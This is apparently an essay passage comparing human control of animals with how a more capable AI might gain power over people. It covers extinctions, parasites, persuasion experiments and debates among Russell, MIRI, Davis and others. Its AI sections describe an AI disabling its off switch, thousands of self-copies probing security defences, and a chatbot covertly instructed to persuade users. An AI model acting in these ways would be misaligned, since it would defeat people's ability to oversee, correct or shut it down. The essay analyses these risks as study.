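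The strongest evidence against Chapman is the disappearance of most of the world's largest land animals. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing at least a tonne that were alive during the last 129,000 years. Only 11 survived to AD 1000. Ritchie, in *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?*, gives figures for genera (groups of closely related species) of large mammals on each continent:

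| Continent | Survived | Died out | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 38 | 10 | 21% |
| Eurasia | 17 | 9 | 35% |
| North America | 13 | 34 | 72% |
| South America | 10 | 50 | 83% |
| Australia | 2 | 14 | 88% |

Losses of large animals were lowest in Africa, where the animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors the longest and may have become wary of them. Losses were highest in Australia and the Americas, which people reached late.

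Researchers still disagree about how far people were responsible for the extinction of large animals. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), a systematic review of 360 papers, found that 23% named humans as the main cause, 23% named climate and 20% named both. Most of the rest named no main cause. Papers in ecology journals tended to favour the human explanation, while those in journals that specialise in the geology and climate of the period tended to favour climate.

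One argument against climate as the cause of the extinctions is that the large mammals survived previous ice ages, which Svenning and colleagues point out were at least as severe. Relatives of elephants lived in North America for 16 million years and disappeared only in the last ice age or soon after. The recent extinctions mostly spared small animals and plants, which a changing climate should also have harmed. The extinctions also happened at very different times in different places, mainly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago in Australia but only about 600 years ago in New Zealand.

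On the other side, *Did climate change drive the extinction of North America's megafauna?* describes a study that used archaeological sites and fossils to estimate how many people and large animals lived in North America at different times. If growing numbers of hunters had wiped out the animals, their numbers should have fallen as the human population rose, but the researchers found no such correlation.

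That result would be more persuasive if extermination required a lot of hunters, but a few may have been enough, because mammoths probably bred much more slowly than feral goats. If mammoths could increase by only 4% a year, killing a little under 4% of them each year would have stopped the population growing. Hunters who killed 6% a year would have reduced 10,000 mammoths to 100 in about two centuries, and few people would have noticed the decline in their own lifetimes. In 2014, Richard Holdaway and colleagues estimated that the people who exterminated New Zealand's moa, a group of giant flightless birds, numbered at most a few thousand.

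Climate and hunting could also have acted together. *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline* (Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer model in which a harsh climate reduced the animals' habitat, but the spread of modern humans played a crucial part in their extinction.

People with stone tools therefore almost certainly helped to exterminate many large species, and nearly all researchers blame people for the extinctions on islands. No other ape has had an effect like this. But hunters who killed the last of their prey did not control it well, since they presumably wanted to keep eating. Their hunting could determine whether mammoths or moa survived, perhaps without their knowing it.

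Chapman is more convincing about the period after the mammoths died out. Human power has grown enormously since then, with little sign that innate intelligence has grown too. A person born 20,000 years ago could probably have learned to fly a helicopter and shoot goats from it, but helicopters did not exist yet.

### Why culture and intelligence aren't exclusive

Cumulative culture depends on unusual mental abilities. Franklin's men had those abilities but lacked the local knowledge. Gua was surrounded by human knowledge but could not learn most of it. Each lacked something essential, which suggests that the human advantage requires both culture and intelligence, and that the credit can't be divided between them.

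The abilities that matter for culture may not look like intelligence. Boyd and colleagues describe experiments in which an adult opened a puzzle box using some obviously unnecessary steps. Children copied every step, while chimpanzees mostly left out the useless ones and got the reward more efficiently. The chimpanzees seem smarter here, and they also did better than people in the matching-pennies experiments. But a child who copies every step can learn to prepare nardoo safely without knowing about vitamins, while someone who skips the steps that seem pointless may prepare it unsafely, as Burke and Wills did.

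Learning from other people is also part of a cognitive advantage. But the forum post's objection is still evidence against a smooth trend in which each increase in intelligence brings more control. Chimpanzees solve problems that baffle monkeys, but neither has spread across the world. Human history is much better evidence of what happens when a species becomes able to accumulate knowledge than of what one very intelligent individual could do without that knowledge.

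### Fungi and cuckoos

Some of the most precise control in nature is exerted by organisms with no intelligence. Fungi of the genus *Ophiocordyceps* infect ants and change their behaviour. Sandra Andersen and colleagues studied one of these fungi in a forest in Thailand in 2009. An infected ant leaves its nest high in the trees, climbs down and bites into the underside of a leaf, typically about 25 centimetres above the ground, where it dies with its jaws locked in place. A stalk then grows out of its body and drops spores onto the forest floor, where they can infect more ants. When the researchers moved dead ants up into the canopy, the fungus didn't develop normally.

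By the standards of animal training, the fungus directs the ant and does so reliably. The ant does something it would never normally do, in roughly the right place and without supervision. The fungus has no nerve cells, so it cannot plan.

Natural selection fitted the fungus to the ant. Fungi vary slightly in the chemicals they release, and those that happen to make ants bite in better places leave more spores. A new strain that left 1% more descendants than its competitors each generation would grow from one in a million to half the population in about 1,400 generations. Selection has had far longer than that. In 2010, researchers described a 48-million-year-old fossil leaf with scars that closely match the bites of infected ants.

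Cuckoos control their hosts in a similar way. A female common cuckoo lays an egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. The chick hatches, pushes the other eggs out and gets the warblers to feed it until it is several times their size. In 1998, Nicholas Davies and colleagues found that a single cuckoo chick's begging call sounds like a whole brood of hungry warblers. The chick needs as much food as a brood, and the call compensates for having only one open mouth to show the parents. Cuckoos that lay in other birds' nests tend to have smaller brains for their size than cuckoos that raise their own young, so their success is unlikely to come from intelligence.

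The honeyguides that lead people to bees also exploit other birds by laying eggs in their nests. In 2012, Claire Spottiswoode and Jeroen Koorevaar reported that newly hatched honeyguides use hooks on their beaks to kill the host's chicks. They do this while still blind, before they could have learned anything about their hosts.

So control can come from a long process of trial and selection as well as from a mind that models its target. The process needs many attempts, a way of keeping what works, and a target that responds in much the same way each time. Human culture can also work like this. For example, a grower who copies his neighbour's successful orchard doesn't need to know why the ants stay in the trees.

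Control that evolves through natural selection tends to be narrow. In 2014, Charissa de Bekker and colleagues infected several species of ant with an *Ophiocordyceps* fungus. It could kill ants it doesn't normally infect, but it made only its natural hosts bite before they died. Natural selection had adapted the fungus to those hosts, and it couldn't adjust its methods to a new one during an infection. Keller and Marian Breland, by contrast, conditioned animals of 38 species in less than two decades.

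The targets of selection can also evolve defences. Reed warblers often throw out eggs that don't look like their own, which favours cuckoos whose eggs are a close match. This contest can go on for thousands of generations without either side understanding it. A target that can investigate the threat may respond much faster. The rabies virus can make an infected dog more likely to bite, which spreads the virus. People had been dying from such bites for thousands of years when Louis Pasteur began studying rabies in 1880, and by 1885 he was giving people a vaccine.

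## What the animal record shows about people facing more capable AI

A gorilla can't investigate what people are doing to its forest, let alone develop a defence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks more capable AI could put people in the same position, which he calls the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible*. The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the human line about ten million years ago. The NZ Herald quotes him as saying that gorillas now have "essentially no future" beyond what people allow.

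Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives people power over other species, that people will build machines with superhuman intelligence, and that people will then have to keep power, forever, over machines more powerful than they are. He uses "power" to mean the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do.

The animal evidence applies only to the first step and supports only part of it. People decide whether gorillas survive, but they have much less control over what a wild gorilla does from day to day.

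The writer Kevin Kelly has objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means very little. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits. Yet chimpanzees still depend on people for their survival. His reply seems right, and it means the warning about more capable AI doesn't require a single scale of intelligence.

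### Cats, emus and elephants

Cegłowski draws the opposite lesson from two examples about cats. In the talk on Idle Words, he imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get a cat into its carrier. However well Hawking understood the cat, he could do nothing if it refused. Cegłowski thinks the comparison is fair because an AI would also start without a body, on a server, and would have to talk people into things. In his second example, Albert Einstein can get the cat into the carrier, but he does it by strength rather than intelligence.

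His third example is the Emu War, which he describes as a victory for guerrilla tactics. It is the weakest of the three, because the army made only a small and brief attempt.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, argues in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* that a person can get a cat into a carrier without force if there is time to condition it. The carrier training in Vienna partly supports this, although it took six weeks.

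MIRI's better reply is that people, unlike cats, can be paid to work, persuaded by abstract arguments and blackmailed, all through text. With an internet connection, a program can trade shares, hire staff and rent more computers. It could also pay someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to put a cat in a carrier. Hawking is helpless in Cegłowski's example only because it leaves out other people, such as the carers he would presumably have asked for help.

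As for the emus, MIRI argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptive side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now have traps, poison and birth control. The general trend supports this, since people have cleared rats from islands. But rats became resistant to the poison warfarin, and most cities still have plenty of them. People have made this progress slowly, against animals that couldn't study them. People could study an AI after an early encounter, so MIRI's argument favours the AI only if it learns faster than they do.

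Davis asks whether an AI would be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, rather than what a person is to a mouse. An elephant has a vastly larger brain than a mouse but doesn't rule mice. He also points out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without producing anything like human power. He doubts that an AI could outwit eight billion people working together.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that an AI needn't be all-powerful to have a decisive advantage, just as people, despite their many limits, have one over chimpanzees. It also predicts that the gap between AI and people will be much larger than the one between elephants and mice, because electronic hardware could run perhaps a million times faster than a brain.

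Davis's comparison is a good warning against assuming that more intelligence always brings more power. It is less useful as a forecast, because elephants have no cumulative culture, while an AI trained on human writing starts with a large part of humanity's.

### Authority and trust

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the word "intelligence" hides the distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They predicted that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

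dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, describes how they draw the disagreement as a chain from capability to power to loss of control. People worried about superintelligence tend to treat the first link as almost automatic, and so work on keeping control of very powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and regulation can stop capability from turning into power in the first place.

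The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that power depends on getting many people to cooperate. He notes that by the common definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in many domains, Donald Trump would be the most intelligent person in the world. Patel thinks Trump's power comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, although a country with many people like him built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

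A reader replied on Patel's site that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share what it learns. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Patel's essay also appeared, another reader suggested that thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue shared goals in ways people would struggle to prevent or even detect. People need a leader to combine their different abilities, but one system might have both a physicist's understanding and a politician's social skill.

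These replies show how copies could organise themselves, but they don't fully answer Patel. People who don't know an AI won't know its copies either, and would have to decide to trust them. But the copies could earn that trust separately, by doing jobs such as running a payroll or a warehouse. If they do these jobs well, people have a commercial reason to give them more authority, and nobody ever has to decide to hand over all power at once.

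The comparison with animals also limits what Patel's examples can show, because Trump and a physicist differ very little in intelligence compared with a person and a cow. A farmer controls his herd even though no cow has ever recognised his authority. He did need the cooperation of other people, such as those who made his fence. An AI might similarly need the trust of only some people to gain power over the rest.

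### What a perfect reasoner can't predict

In a chaotic system, small errors in measurement grow very quickly. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, used pinball to argue that this limits what any intelligence could predict, even one that never made a mistake in reasoning.

Suppose the error in a pinball's predicted position grows tenfold with every bounce, and a prediction is useless once the error reaches 10 centimetres. Someone who knows the starting position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict three bounces. Measuring it a million times more precisely, to about the width of an atom, adds only six more. A better reasoner with the same measurement can't predict any further, because the missing information is about the ball's position rather than the theory.

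People may be unpredictable in a similar way, since a remark overheard on a train can change whom someone marries. An opponent can also be unpredictable on purpose, like a player in matching pennies who tosses the coin to choose heads or tails.

Controlling something often requires much less than predicting it. A good pinball player can keep the ball in play for minutes by watching it and reacting, without knowing where it will be ten bounces later. A cattle handler who steps back when a cow moves does much the same. A controller can also arrange the surroundings so that an animal's exact movements don't matter. The people who poisoned the rats on Hawea Island didn't need to know where any particular rat would be on a given day.

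Unpredictability does the most damage to a long secret plan that must work the first time, because the planner can't correct it along the way. It does little to stop an AI that people have already put in charge of something and that can adjust its decisions every day. Unpredictability also limits people trying to keep an AI under control, as it limited SeaWorld's control of the orca Tilikum.

### A shared language

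Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want. Because an AI shares a language with people, it has tools for controlling them that people lack with animals. It can make offers, describe rewards that will come next month, and threaten people with things they have never experienced. It can also ask why someone refused and try again.

Language also helps people facing a more capable AI. They can bargain, check its claims with a friend and warn others about a trick. A trade between people and an AI should also be much easier to arrange than one between people and ants. But even if ants could agree to clean a house, a robot vacuum would cost less, and whether an AI wanted to trade with people would similarly depend on what they could still do more cheaply than machines.

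*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on how much influence conversation gives. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

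The 56 elite human debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The best performers won up to £1,000. The table's first column of figures gives the average change in agreement, in percentage points, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
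| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

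Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed. Normally it wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how much people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

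The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information rather than from a deeper understanding of the person it is talking to. This should worry people who hoped they would be safe as long as no machine could read their minds. It also suggests that limiting how much a machine can write would be a simple defence.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting people donate some of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

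Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that their essay understates AI's impact. The donation experiment is evidence against their prediction about persuasion, but it isn't conclusive. Giving 21 pence to a children's charity is hardly against most people's interests, so the result doesn't show that an AI could persuade someone to give up their house.

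The effects also faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But in experiments like these, researchers pay people to give the argument their attention.

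### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views while they used it for their own purposes. They built one with web search, voice and the other usual features, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some people in this group had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

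| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |

The one-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. If it is real, it could matter at scale, since one point among ten million users is 100,000 people. But it is a very small effect for eight weeks of access to someone's daily conversations.

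The chatbot rarely had a chance to argue about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had seen it mention the subject. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to every group's daily news page and suggested financial topics for conversation. That raised the share to 60% by the end, but the chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

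Lack of opportunity doesn't explain all the difference. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those who gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The hidden arguments were short, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People still noticed them. They were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it.

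The remote-controlled pen that caught Valerie the dachshund had the same limitation. It worked well once she was inside, but most of the effort went into getting her there. A company or an AI that could decide what people talk about would have much more influence than this chatbot did.

The experiment probably underestimates what a determined persuader could do, because the researchers told the chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions instead of training it to persuade. On the other hand, they paid people to use it at least ten times a week and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views. Opinions on abortion would presumably be harder to change.

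### Trained on human writing

AI systems now learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including millions of letters, novels and arguments. This gives them a great deal of evidence about what people want and how they justify it, and animal trainers never had anything comparable. Cegłowski thinks a very advanced mind might be no better at thinking like a human than people are at thinking like a cat, which was a reasonable worry in 2016 but is less so now.

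The same training could make an AI's aims more like people's. Davis argues that an AI would need to understand morality to manipulate anyone, because people distrust those who seem to have none. He sees no great technical difficulty in getting an AI that understands morality to behave morally. He suggests choosing a group of admirable dead people and telling the AI never to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The people have to be dead so that the AI can't manipulate their preferences.

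MIRI replies that someone can learn what a stranger wants without coming to want it too. Animal control has many examples, such as the hunters who used goats' need for company to find and shoot them. Training on human writing clearly improves an AI's knowledge of people, but its effect on the AI's aims is therefore much less certain.

### Makers and owners

People build AI systems, own the computers they run on and decide what to train them for, whereas gorillas did not create humans. This is the most obvious reason to expect a better outcome for people than for gorillas.

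Davis thinks the makers can solve much of the problem with an off switch. They could put a device inside the machine, out of its reach, that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade. He accepts that something could go wrong, or that a malicious person could build a machine without the switch. Russell objects that a superintelligent machine would have thought of the switch too. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable the switch, because the machine can't achieve its goal once it has been turned off.

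Fu Manchu, an orangutan at the Omaha zoo, used a piece of wire to escape several times from an enclosure guarded by professionals. If builders can overlook a weakness that an orangutan finds, they can probably overlook one that an AI more capable than they are would find.

Russell would prefer to build machines that have a reason not to disable their off switch. He proposes making a machine uncertain about what people want and giving it the goal of helping them get it. Suppose such a machine estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth -10. The expected value is 2 if the machine goes ahead, but 6 if it waits for the owner to decide and he stops the plan only if it is bad. The machine therefore has a reason to let him keep control of the switch.

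This depends on how good the owner's judgment is. If he judges plans correctly with probability r, waiting for him is worth

10 × r − 4

Deferring to the owner beats going ahead only if r, the chance that he is right, is more than 0.6. A machine that knew its owner was right only half the time would do better, by the owner's standards, to ignore him. Similarly, vets who sincerely want what is good for a cat don't let it decide whether to have an injection.

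The owners also have to know what their training has produced. Von Osten owned, fed and taught Hans for years without noticing that the horse was watching people's heads. Belyaev's team chose which foxes bred, and got friendly animals that weren't particularly obedient. Both had the advantage of being much more intelligent than their animals, which weren't trying to hide anything. People might not have either advantage with a more capable AI.

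Most people don't own any of these AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies with the most persuasive AI could decide which positions it argues for. Even if people as a whole keep control of AI, a few could use it to gain control over the rest.

### Copies and speed

Fu Manchu's main advantage over his keepers was time. An AI that can copy itself could have more time as well as more intelligence. MIRI imagines a rack of computers with an Einstein on each one. If one of them learns something, the others could know it almost immediately, whereas Sydney's cockatoos took years to spread the trick of opening bins.

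If a security measure stops 99.9% of attempts and 1,000 copies of an AI each try something different, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. If the copies are so alike that they all try the same thing, the chance is still only 1 in 1,000. Rats survived warfarin because they were not all alike, but identical copies of an AI could also have the same weaknesses, so a defence that stopped one might stop them all.

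Speed is a separate advantage. Davis argues that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine could eventually do the same work. MIRI answers that time matters a great deal. A scientist who thinks a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour.

That figure applies only to thinking. MIRI acknowledges that if a discovery depends on building a particle accelerator, construction may take longer than the thinking. Learning about another agent can also take longer than the thinking. A trainer who thought a million times faster would still have had to wait for the Viennese cats to walk into their carriers, and the fox breeders would still have had to wait for cubs to grow up. Speed helps most with work that is mainly computation, such as writing software or finding faults in it. When an AI needs to see how people react, it has to wait for them, though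 it could test different approaches on millions of people at once.

### Machines that still need people

AI systems need people to supply their chips and electricity and to repair their networks. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argues in the newsletter *Import AI 462* that the arrival of self-sufficient AI depends on humanoid robots. Until machines can maintain their own power stations and factories, an AI that killed everyone would eventually stop working.

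This gives such an AI a good reason not to exterminate people, if it cares about its own future and plans ahead. It could still exterminate them by accident, as hunters may have done to mammoths.

The comparison with gorillas also fits less well if an AI depends on people. People don't need gorillas, but owners of working elephants need the elephants' labour, so they have an interest in keeping them alive and obedient. An AI that needed people would have a similar interest, and might pay them well or control them more closely than people control most wild animals.

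If an AI needed people, their bargaining power would depend on whether they could withhold their work, as a honeyguide can and a fenced cow mostly can't. Engineers would have considerable power over an AI if they could all stop maintaining its data centre, but a single engineer whom the owners could replace within days would have very little.

### People can organise

Gorillas can't warn gorillas in another forest about hunters, let alone agree on a response. People can publish a warning worldwide within minutes, pass laws and spend years investigating a threat. They wouldn't have to discover an AI's methods one victim at a time, as rats do with a new poison. This is a strong argument for Davis's scepticism about anyone outwitting eight billion people.

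But the eight billion people would have to unite first. India's courts, city authorities and animal-rights groups have struggled to agree on what to do about street dogs, even though the dogs can't take part in the debate. An AI could offer some people money or protection in return for their support, and could argue with each of the others separately.

People have also taken control of other people. In 1519, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers. Through interpreters, he allied with the Aztecs' enemies, tens of thousands of whom helped him take the capital in 1521. Smallpox had already killed many of its defenders. The Aztecs vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, but the peoples of Mexico never united against them.

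Russell sees similar trouble in regulating AI. He thinks researchers and governments could agree on safe designs, partly because accidents would hurt the whole industry. He is less hopeful about enforcement, since one group could remove the safeguards and deploy its own system. He isn't encouraged by people's record over decades of trying to stop malicious software.

People often refuse an unfair deal even when refusing costs them money, which could make them harder to control than most animals. But the extortion experiments suggest this resistance weakens when people know they are dealing with a machine and have time to get used to it.
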